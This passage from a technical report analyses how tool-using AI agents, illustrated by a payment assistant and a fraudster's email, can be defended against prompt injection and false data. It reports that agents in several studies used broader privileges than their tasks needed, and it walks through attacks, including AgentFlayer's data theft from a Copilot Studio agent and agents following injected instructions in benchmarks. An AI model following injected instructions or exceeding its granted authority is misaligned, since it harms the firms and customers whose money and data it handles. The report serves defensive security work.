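Their solution gives no credit for a sentence that the model has copied or that adds nothing to the question. Any other sentence earns credit if the passages support it. The training also compares individual sentences, whereas the standard method gives every sentence in an answer the same reward. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of the sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

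This could improve long reports, but the firm wants the model to copy account numbers. Support from any passage also counts toward the reward, so a model could earn it by repeating the fraudster's email. The reward does not measure whether the model relied on the source it cites.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest a reward that comes closer to measuring whether a model relies on the sources it cites. During training, software would run their planting probe on the model's answers and penalise the model whenever a citation followed the planted words. This needs a second run for each example but no judge. They have not tried it. Because their probe always adds the words at the end of a passage, a model might learn to ignore stray words there without relying any more on its cited sources.

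For the bank-details answer, the firm can get most of the benefit by accepting only the registry as evidence and comparing the digits, both of which are inexpensive. The table shows what each choice adds and how the employee could still receive a wrong number or a misleading citation.

| Choice | What it guarantees | Cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers issued by software | The cited document was in the context | Very low | 9082 with a valid pointer to the registry |
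| Exact quotation | The quoted words are in the cited document | Slightly longer input or output | A real quotation from the fraudster's email, or one that does not match the answer |
| Stored copy and hash | The auditor can see what the model read | Storage | The entry was already false |
| Citation repair | Nothing, though it often finds a better source | 0.015 to 1.6 seconds per claim | 9082 with a more convincing citation |
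| Registry as the only evidence | No email supplies the number directly | A rule for each kind of question | Someone has put a false number in the registry |
| Comparing the digits | The cited source contains the number | Very low | The assistant cites the email, which does contain 9082 |
| Perplexity filter | Nothing, though it removes crude attack text | One scoring pass over each source | A fluent email |
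| Causal source verification | Nothing, though it flags some laundered answers | One extra model pass per source | Two copies of the email, or an answer that cites the email openly |
| Training reward | Nothing about any single answer | Training the model | A model that faithfully repeats a false email |

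## Finding out what retrieved text could make the agent do

Accepting only the registry as evidence protects the assistant's answer but not its payment call, which could still contain the account number from the email. Before restricting the tools, the firm needs to know what an outsider could do with them if the model followed any instruction in the retrieved text. An auditor can work this out from the list of tools and the accounts they use, without attacking the system.

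### The confused deputy

The fraudster has no access to the firm's bank account, but the assistant does. The assistant could therefore become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to the folder that held the billing records, and it let users choose a file for its debugging output. A user chose the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user could not have overwritten the file directly, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

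The firm's bank is in the same position as that operating system. It receives a payment order under the firm's own login and can't tell that the account number came from a stranger's email. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traces every attack on agents' tools to a similar cause, called "principal trust inversion". Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might have sorted some of them differently.

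### Listing the tools

For each tool, the auditor records the credentials it runs under, what it reads, what it changes, whether it can send data out, and whether anyone can undo its effects. Suppose the firm set up the accounts assistant with logins it already had:

| Tool | Credentials | Reads | Changes | Can send data out | Can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry search | A finance employee's login, which can also edit entries | Suppliers' addresses and bank accounts | Nothing | No | Nothing to undo |
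| Mailbox search | The accounts mailbox | All email, including email from strangers | Nothing | No | Nothing to undo |
| Send email | The accounts mailbox | Nothing | What other people believe the firm has told them | Yes, to any address | No |
| Make payment | The firm's bank login, with no limit on the amount | Nothing | The firm's bank balance | Yes, in the payment reference | Rarely, once the money has left |

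A tool's credentials matter because they may allow more than the tool was built to do. The registry search only reads, but it runs under a login that can edit. If a developer later adds an editing function, or the search has a bug, text in an email could lead the agent to change the registry. A read-only login would remove that risk with almost no effort.

Some ways of sending data out are easy to overlook. Zenity points out that any tool that writes can do it, for example by editing a document or updating a customer record. In one exercise MITRE describes, researchers opened a ticket on a company's public support site. An engineer asked an AI assistant to help with the ticket, and the assistant posted details of other tickets as a reply, where the researchers could read them. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can send data out, because the address it requests can contain the data.

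The audit shows how much authority the assistant has, but how much it needs depends on the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs access to that issue's page and comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to post anything. Similarly, the accounts assistant doesn't need the payment tool to answer a question about bank details.

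### Tracing paths to a consequential call

The auditor then starts from each text an outsider can write and follows it to every call that could do serious harm. The accounts assistant has at least four such paths:

| Path | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Email, mailbox search, payment | The firm pays Halden's invoice into the account ending in 9082 |
| Email, mailbox search, registry search, outgoing email | A stranger receives the suppliers' bank details |
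| Email, mailbox search, outgoing email | Customers receive false bank details from the firm's real address |
| Email, finance employee, registry, payment | The assistant pays a false account that it found in the registry |

The first path may need only a false account number, with no injected instruction. On the second path, the firm has authorised every call, and the harm comes from combining them. The fourth path goes through a person and doesn't use the mailbox search, so an auditor who looked only at the assistant would miss it.

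Paths can also loop. If the mailbox search covers sent mail, a false statement in an email the assistant sent may later be retrieved as a message from inside the firm. The auditor should therefore ask where each tool's output is stored and whether the assistant can retrieve it.

### A customer-service agent that any email could trigger

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack in which such a path led from a stranger's email to a company's customer records. Microsoft had promoted a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents. Zenity Labs built a simplified replica and attacked it. The agent was meant to forward customers' requests to the right representative. It could read a file of account owners, look up customer records in Salesforce and send email. Any message to its inbox triggered it.

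According to MITRE, the researchers first sent an email asking for a reply to an address they chose. From the reply, they learned that an agent was reading the inbox, that email activated it and that it could send email. They used further messages to learn the names of its file and its Salesforce tool, then asked it to email them the data. Without anyone having to click or approve anything, the agent sent the whole file, which had about ten rows in the replica, and then dozens of customer records.

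Zenity Labs describes the agent retrieving only as many customer records as would fit in one email, although the heading above that description refers to the entire database. MITRE says the agent retrieved every customer record. The exercise used a replica, so it does not show that anyone stole data from McKinsey.

Zenity Labs reported the problem in February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix two months later. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. Zenity Labs infers from its own tests that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions. It says differently worded instructions would still work, but gives no success rate.

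The audit would have revealed this path before any attack. Strangers could activate the agent, its lookup tool covered many customers, and its email tool accepted any address. Since the agent only needed to forward requests to the company's own staff, its email tool could have been limited to staff addresses, which would have blocked this route whatever the wording of the email. SecurityWeek reports that more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet have been found, but we can't tell from that number how many had the same combination of tools.

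### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A full audit takes time, so developers also use quick screens. In 2025, Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker may be able to make it leak the data. The accounts assistant and the Copilot Studio agent have all three.

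Later that year, Meta proposed the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes things or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property includes payments and edits as well as messages, so the rule covers more cases than the trifecta does.

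The trifecta tests for data theft but misses other harms. The security company Tenable (2025) manipulated a Copilot Studio agent into changing the price of a tour, then got the tour for free. The price change itself did not require sending out private data. If the firm took away the accounts assistant's email tool, the trifecta would be broken (except for any data that fits in a payment reference), but the fraudster could still redirect the invoice.

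That assistant would still violate the Rule of Two, since it reads strangers' email, has access to the bank and can move money. Removing either the email tool or the payment tool would make it comply. But it could still tell the employee that Halden's account ends in 9082, and she might make the payment herself.

The rule also applies to one session at a time, so it can miss an instruction an attacker planted in the agent's memory during an earlier session. Both screens are too coarse to measure improvement. A tool that can pay only accounts in the registry counts the same as one that can pay anybody, although the restriction blocks the most direct fraud. Failing a screen is a good reason to stop and investigate, but the paths still need tracing when an agent passes.

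### How agents use authority without outside limits

An audit assumes that the model might do whatever the retrieved text suggests. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. They connected agents to ten real services, including email, files, databases and cloud computing, with 122 tools in total, in an environment they could reset after each attack. A language model wrote 100 ordinary tasks, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 injected requests, each with a plausible reason. They ran each task with five randomly chosen injections, which gave 500 attack cases per model and setting.

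| Model | Step-by-step agent, ASR | Planning agent, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The step-by-step agents chose each tool after seeing the previous result, while the planning agents wrote a complete plan first. Planning helped three of the four models. Even with planning, most attacks succeeded, presumably because no software enforced the plan.

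Zhang and colleagues tested four models, too few to support their conclusion that more capable models tend to be easier to manipulate, and GPT-5 had the second-lowest attack success rate among the step-by-step agents. The paper does not define a successful attack, so the rates could include attempted calls that did no damage. The agents had no added defences, and the software placed the injections where the agents would encounter them. The results support auditing an agent as though it might follow an injection, but they do not estimate how often a current commercial product would do so.

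An agent may also use more authority than it needs when nobody is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, but any of the six could complete the task. A calendar question, for example, might come with a tool that reads only the calendar and another that opens the user's whole workspace. Some calls to the narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers measured how often a model used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one.

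Six of the models did so in more than 30% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B did in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 tasks, but it turned to one in 13 tasks after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

General safety training did not reliably reduce the use of unnecessarily broad tools. It cut one small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful actions from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools worked less well once those tools had failed. Training aimed at reducing the use of unnecessarily broad tools worked better, and lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%.

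The rates depend heavily on the setup, since real agents rarely have six interchangeable tools and a user might not mind the agent using a broad tool after two failures. The auditor should include every tool the agent can reach, even one that the developer added only as a backup, because a temporary fault in the narrow tool may be enough to make the agent use the backup.

### The dispute over training models to resist injection

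Fewer of these paths would matter if a model could be trained to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) argues for this approach. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trains to find successful injections. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that the model learns alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI then uses the attacks to train the models it sells.

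GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. It also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting prices to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of capability or increase in unnecessary refusals. Training at this scale can cover far more attacks than human testers could write.

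Christodorescu and colleagues object that a security boundary should behave the same way every time, and a language model does not. Even if it denies 99% of unauthorised requests, attackers can look for the other 1%. Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction it retrieves, because some text, such as tool documentation, has to influence what an agent does. The model has to distinguish legitimate instructions from others, and an attacker can try to imitate the legitimate ones.

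Cisco, which sells security products, similarly argues from tests of 15 commercial models that the security perimeter has to move outside the model. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time in a single message and 24.7% over a conversation. Cisco's tests appear to use prompts sent directly to the model, so they are weaker evidence about retrieved text.

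Much of the disagreement is about whether resistance to known attacks carries over to new ones. OpenAI's own results look good, but an outside test shows much less progress. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a benchmark of indirect injections, and Anthropic published results from it for its own and competing models. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so these figures call for some caution, but the gain on direct injections apparently did little for indirect ones.

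Training a model against injection may also do little to protect it from false statements that contain no instruction, such as the fraudster's new account number. A model can ignore hidden instructions and still accept fabricated evidence as true, as the search agents that Chen and colleagues tested did.

It makes sense to use the most resistant model available, because it can refuse attacks that no rule covers. But the firm should assume that some attacks will succeed when it decides how much authority to give the model.

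### What developers' success rates mean for a payment

Anthropic includes tests of injection in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on the Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
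| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's newest figure comes from a news article, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. That would leave a failure rate of about 2.9% for indirect injections, the kind of attack that matters to an agent reading email. This rate can't be compared with the Gray Swan rates, because the attacks and the number of attempts may differ.

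A model's attack success rate also varies with the environment and the attacker. According to VentureBeat, an attacker that adapted to Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's added safeguards. The 7.03% rate is 14 times the model's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero in 129 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

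Attackers also choose their methods deliberately. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that found an attack success rate of 0.00%, and a later report by an independent researcher of 60–80% in a small number of trials with a targeted attack.

Suppose the 0.2% did apply to the accounts assistant. If it wrote a bad draft reply once in 500 hostile emails, an employee could delete the draft. If it redirected a payment of 12,400 euros at the same rate, the firm would lose an average of 24.80 euros per hostile email, and the fraudster can keep sending them at almost no cost. In practice, the firm would lose nothing for a while and then lose 12,400 euros at once, which it probably couldn't recover.

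The assistant's payment tool also has no limit, so an attacker could use an injection to try to take much more than the value of one invoice. If the account holds 2 million euros and one successful attack could empty it, the average loss per attempt is 10,000 euros at a success rate of 0.5% and 4,000 euros at 0.2%. If software outside the model capped total payments at 15,000 euros, the average loss would be no more than 75 euros at the higher rate. In this example, the cap would reduce the expected loss far more than upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

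## Limiting tool calls with permission policies

A payment cap works only if software outside the model enforces it. If the cap is only written into the assistant's instructions, a fraudster's email could still cause the model to exceed it. The firm can instead put a checker between the model and the tools. The checker compares each tool call with a permission policy, a set of rules about which calls the agent may make.

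### Checking a call before it runs

When the model proposes a call, the checker looks for a rule covering the tool and its arguments, and the software executes the call only if the policy allows it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes three responses to a blocked call: stopping the agent, asking the user, or sending the model an error message. Shi and He's team normally sends the error message, which gives the reason for the block and tells the model to continue with the user's task. An agent that has followed an injected instruction can then still finish its legitimate work.

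The checker always returns the same result for the same call and policy, however persuasive the email was. But this only helps if every call goes through the checker. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, but it then doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent.

Nor does a policy on tool calls control what the assistant writes, so its answer could still contain the false account number.

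### From coarse limits to fine ones

| Limit | Example for the accounts assistant | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | No payment tool while it answers questions | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Read-only credentials | A registry login that cannot edit | Reading every supplier's details |
| Permissions for each task | The payment tool only after a request to pay | A payment to anyone during that task |
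| Limits on arguments | Only Halden, 12,400 euros and the account in the registry | The same payment twice |
| Limits that depend on earlier calls | No payment once the assistant has read outside email | A false number already in the registry |
| Expiry | One payment, within the hour | One wrong payment |

The registry itself enforces the read-only login, so that limit holds even if the checker has a bug. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds limits on how much data a tool returns to the model. If the registry search returned only Halden's entry, an injected instruction could not make the assistant email the other suppliers' details from that search.

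### A policy for one payment

A policy for paying Halden's invoice could read:

```
allow  search_mailbox
allow  search_registry  if supplier = "Halden Paper"
allow  make_payment     if payee    = "Halden Paper"
                        and amount  = 12,400 euros
                        and account = account in Halden's registry entry
                        once only, within one hour
block  everything else
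```

The payee and amount come from the employee's request. She did not give an account number, so the checker looks it up in the registry and ignores any number the model suggests. Here are three calls the model might propose:

| Proposed call | List of allowed tools | Full policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Halden 12,400 euros, account ending 4417 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay Halden 12,400 euros, account ending 9082 | Allowed | Blocked, because the account differs from the registry |
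| Email the suppliers' bank details to a stranger | Blocked | Blocked, because the task does not need email |

The employee asked for a payment, so a list of allowed tools has to include the payment tool. The list therefore would not block the call with the changed account number, where the tool, payee and amount are all correct.

### Using permissions that services already define

Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long. A system called MiniScope instead starts from permissions that online services already define. Under OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account, these permissions are called scopes. A scope for managing all mail, for example, may include a narrower one for reading it. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), MiniScope derives this hierarchy automatically, so least privilege does not depend on a handwritten policy.

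Several sets of scopes may be enough for the same task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope chooses between them with an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which each choice is a whole number. A simple problem of this kind gives each scope $s$ a cost $w_s$ and sets $x_s$ to 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it does not:

$$\min \sum_s w_s x_s \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{s \text{ covers } c} x_s \geq 1 \text{ for every planned call } c$$

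The program's answer depends on the cost assigned to each scope, and more than one answer may be best. Suppose an assistant needs to look up an invoice, and the service accepts a scope for invoices and contracts or one for invoices and payroll (cost 3 each), or a scope for all documents (cost 5). The program rejects the broadest scope but can't choose between the other two. Neither includes the other, so someone has to decide whether it is worse to expose contracts or payroll. The MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its program has a single best answer.

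Scopes are also too coarse to protect the payment to Halden. A scope that allows payments would normally cover both account numbers.

### Updating the policy during a task

Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool call based on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent retrieves anything.

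An agent sometimes learns what a task requires only after starting it. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The agent learns that it has to post a summary on Slack, a messaging service, only after opening the email. After each tool call, a language model therefore decides whether the policy might need an update. It makes this decision without seeing the tool's result, but sees the result when writing the update.

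Since the result may contain an attack, a solver (a program that checks logical statements) compares the old policy $P$ with the new one, $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An update that would allow any new call needs approval. An injected email therefore can't silently give the agent another tool.

This guarantee is only as strong as the first policy. Suppose that policy allows a payment of 12,400 euros to Halden but does not restrict the account number, because the employee did not mention one. After reading the fraudster's email, the language model changes the policy to allow only the account ending in 9082. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so the solver accepts it. The checker will now allow the fraudulent payment and block the correct one. To prevent this, the firm's software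 would have to put the account number from the registry into the policy before the assistant reads any email.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with prompt injections in the tools' results. For a GPT-4o agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on utility. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted most of the AgentDojo attacks, and Progent reduced their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

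In these tests, the software approved every wider policy to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not restrain the agent. The low rates mainly show that GPT-4o wrote sensible policies. Even when the first policy was never updated, the GPT-4o agent's rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%.

### Checking where an argument came from

Progent can compare an account number with a fixed value, but its rules can't require the number to come from the registry. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) adds this kind of check. Before the agent retrieves anything, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, how often the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. The source can be the request, a trusted record, or a particular field in a named tool's output.

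In one example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. An injected tool result leads the model to propose the same payment to Mallory. ToolFence blocks it because the recipient does not match the request. The agent can still use the injected result as information, but the result can't create a permission.

ToolFence also reserves the single permitted use before it sends a payment. It releases the reservation only after confirming that the payment did not happen, so a lost reply from the bank can't cause a second payment.

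On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of the four models Li and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-max, the rate had been 21.2% without a defence, and utility without an attack fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. They also removed parts of ToolFence in turn and tested it on ASB with Llama-3.3-70B:

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
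| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| No checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| No new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |

Almost five times as many attacks succeeded without the argument checks. When no new permissions were added to the first policy, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence, because that policy had left out steps the tasks needed.

In a further test, Li and colleagues added one type of limit at a time and counted how many of 285 unauthorised calls remained. A list of allowed tools blocked 31, checking the arguments' sources blocked another 23, and limits on the stage of the task and the number of uses blocked 113 each. The researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test set, and these probably account for most or all of the 226 calls that the last two limits blocked. The totals therefore probably understate the relative importance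 of the source check. Without those 226 calls, the tool list would have missed 28 of 59, and the source check would have blocked all but 5 of those 28.

All 5 came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's. The same could happen at the firm if the fraudster persuades the employee to type 9082 into her request. A policy that accepts the account in her request would allow the payment, but the policy above would block it because it compares the account with the registry.

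### Limits based on the request and earlier calls

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent and tool. Its system, SEAgent, labels each tool by properties such as whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy. SEAgent records the calls in a task as a graph and checks it for forbidden paths. One rule blocks a sensitive action if the agent has already received unfiltered text from outside.

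For the accounts assistant, this rule could block every payment after a mailbox search. It would stop the fraud even if nobody had anticipated a changed account number. But it would also stop a legitimate payment if the assistant had to read an emailed invoice first. The firm could split the work into one task that reads the invoice and another that pays it without any email in the context.

SEAgent also limits how long an earlier call affects later ones. After each round of conversation, it clears both its record of calls and the retrieved text in the context. If the record never expired, one web search could block an unrelated action days later. Clearing the record but leaving the text would let an old injection influence later calls undetected. When a later request needs an earlier result, SEAgent restores that result along with its origin.

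Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their benchmarks succeeded and that the agent completed about as many tasks as without protection. However, they measured attacks and completed tasks on different benchmarks, so these results provide little evidence of how often the rules would block legitimate work that begins with outside text. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let a harmful call through.

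*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that derives a short-lived certificate from the user's message alone. The certificate lists the actions, records and amounts that the message justifies. A tool call has to satisfy both this certificate and the organisation's standing permissions. If a user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the software first issues a certificate for reading, and issues one for deletion only after the user has chosen the record.

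A mistaken certificate can give the agent more authority than the user wanted, but not more than the organisation allows. In 306 trials on synthetic tasks, the system completed no unsafe action. However, it accepted unsafe proposals as drafts at rates of 9–27%, so the protection also depends on what happens to the drafts. A further restriction eliminated these unsafe drafts but substantially reduced utility.

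### Asking what caused a call

A checker can also examine why the agent proposed a call. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this by running the model again with altered text, much like the tests of whether a model relied on a cited source.

When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard has a language model rewrite the retrieved text to keep its facts but weaken any instructions. The model turns data that looks like a tool call into ordinary sentences, and commands into reports of what the text says. The agent then chooses its call again using the rewritten text, with its earlier actions unchanged. If it no longer chooses the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If it chooses the same tool with different arguments, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task.

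The quantity behind this test is the control effect of the retrieved text on a call $c$:

$$\text{control effect} = \ln p(c \mid \text{original text}) - \ln p(c \mid \text{rewritten text})$$

It is similar to the signed measure of a source's influence on an answer, but it measures influence on a tool call. Commercial models often don't expose the probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call appears again in the second run.

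None of four standard attacks succeeded on AgentDojo with any of the four models tested. An average task took about three times as long. An adaptive attacker then had 200 attempts on each of 61 cases, and succeeded in 4 (7%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 (10%) with Llama-3.3-70B. With so few cases, the true rates could be about twice as high, but the other defences tested failed in 25–82% of cases. All the successful attacks led the agent to open a particular website, which could pass as a reasonable step in the user's task.

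AttriGuard does less well when an attack builds up over many steps. Li and colleagues, who tested it as a competitor to ToolFence, found that such attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded 38% of the time with AttriGuard, compared with 76% without a defence.

AttriGuard would also probably miss the changed account number. The sentence "Halden's account now ends in 9082" contains no instruction, so the rewritten text would keep it and the agent would propose the same payment. He et al. exclude attacks in which the user lets a critical argument be determined entirely by text that an attacker can change. This exclusion and a similar one for attacks without tool calls removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. AttriGuard is therefore more useful for stopping payments the user didn't request than for catching a false account number in a requested payment.

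### Who writes the policy

| Author | What the author can judge well | What the author may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What each tool does | The needs of a particular firm or task |
| Administrator | The firm's limits, such as a payment cap | Exceptions that one task needs |
| User | What the task is for | The effects of a permission, or a number supplied by a fraudster |
| Language model | The likely needs of many different requests | Permissions it omits or grants without need |

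A language model can write a policy for each request much faster than a person can, but *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that were sensitive or unused. Telling the model to be stricter would not fix both errors. People can write better policies when they know which tools to trust. On ASB, Shi and colleagues found that handwritten rules could reduce the attack success rate to zero.

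What the language model reads before it writes the policy also matters. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents a system that sets a coding agent's maximum permissions for a task before any retrieved text is available. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its rules. The solver detects such a change, but someone still has to refuse it. Users may not be careful enough to do so. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

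For the accounts assistant, an administrator could set the cap and require every account number to come from the registry. A language model could then fill in the payee and amount from the employee's request. Progent supports such layers, but it checks a lower layer only if the higher one neither allows nor forbids the call. An administrator's rule that allows payments up to 15,000 euros would therefore override a task rule that restricts the account. The administrator should instead forbid payments above 15,000 euros, leaving smaller ones to the task policy. Zhu and Wang avoid this problem by requiring both layers to allow the call.

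### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

A rule that allowed payments to any account in the registry would block the fraudster's new account number but not an injected instruction to send the 12,400 euros to the wrong supplier. Permissions can also become too broad during a task. ToolFence lets a second language model approve steps that the first policy left out. An attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful action look necessary, and Li and colleagues report that this second model may then grant too much. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such long attacks, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max.

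Narrow rules block legitimate work. When Li and colleagues tested a defence that only removes tools, the share of AgentDojo tasks that Qwen3-max completed when not under attack fell from 66.3% to 48.3%. If Halden issued a credit note that reduced the invoice to 12,200 euros, the accounts department's policy would block the correct payment. If this happens often, the staff may ask for looser rules or make the payments themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends counting false denials and the work they cause for users, as well as blocked attacks.

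### Tools whose descriptions hide their effects

A tool's description can contain a prompt injection, since the model reads it when choosing which tool to call. ToolFence writes its policies from a separate list of reviewed tools, so a poisoned description may influence which calls the agent proposes but can't add a permission. On MCPTox, a benchmark of such attacks, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 38.1% to 6.1%.

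A tool that does something other than what it declares is harder to deal with. Suppose the firm installs an invoice reader that also sends a copy of each invoice to its maker. The checker allows the call because reading an invoice is permitted and the arguments are right. Ji and colleagues assume tools come from a trusted source, and Zhu and Wang assume tools declare their effects honestly. The firm therefore has to restrict what the tool itself can reach, for example by running it without internet access and with a login that can read only invoices.

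## Separating the agent's plan from the text it retrieves

A permission policy checks a tool call only after the model has proposed it, and by then the model has often read the fraudster's email. Some designs never show the email to the model that chooses the calls. Retrieved text can then fill in a value, such as an invoice number, but it can't add a payment to the plan.

### Two models and a controller

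*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees retrieved text. The quarantined model reads retrieved text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them and stores retrieved text under variable names.

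Suppose the employee asks for a summary of Halden's latest email. The privileged model issues commands for the controller to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and have it summarised. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then issues a command to display VAR2. An instruction in the email could corrupt the summary, but the model that can make payments receives only the names of the variables, not their contents.

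Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "invoice" or "complaint", the controller can check that the output is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. Free-form text could contain the injected instructions.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single bug that passes retrieved text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

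In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a further weakness. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, so a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The pattern protects the control flow (which operations run and in what order) but not the data flow (which values those operations receive). At the firm, the planned payment to Halden would still go ahead, but into the account ending in 9082.

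### One payment through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. If the employee asks the assistant to pay Halden Paper 12,400 euros for the invoice it emailed, the model might write:

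```
email   = search_mailbox("latest invoice from Halden Paper")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account should we pay?", email)
make_payment(payee="Halden Paper", amount=12400, account=account)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these record the value's sources and who may read it. By the last line, the sources are:

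| Value | Source |
|---|---|
| Payee, Halden Paper | The employee's request |
| Amount, 12,400 euros | The employee's request |
| Email | An outside sender |
| Account ending in 9082 | The quarantined model, reading the outside sender's email |

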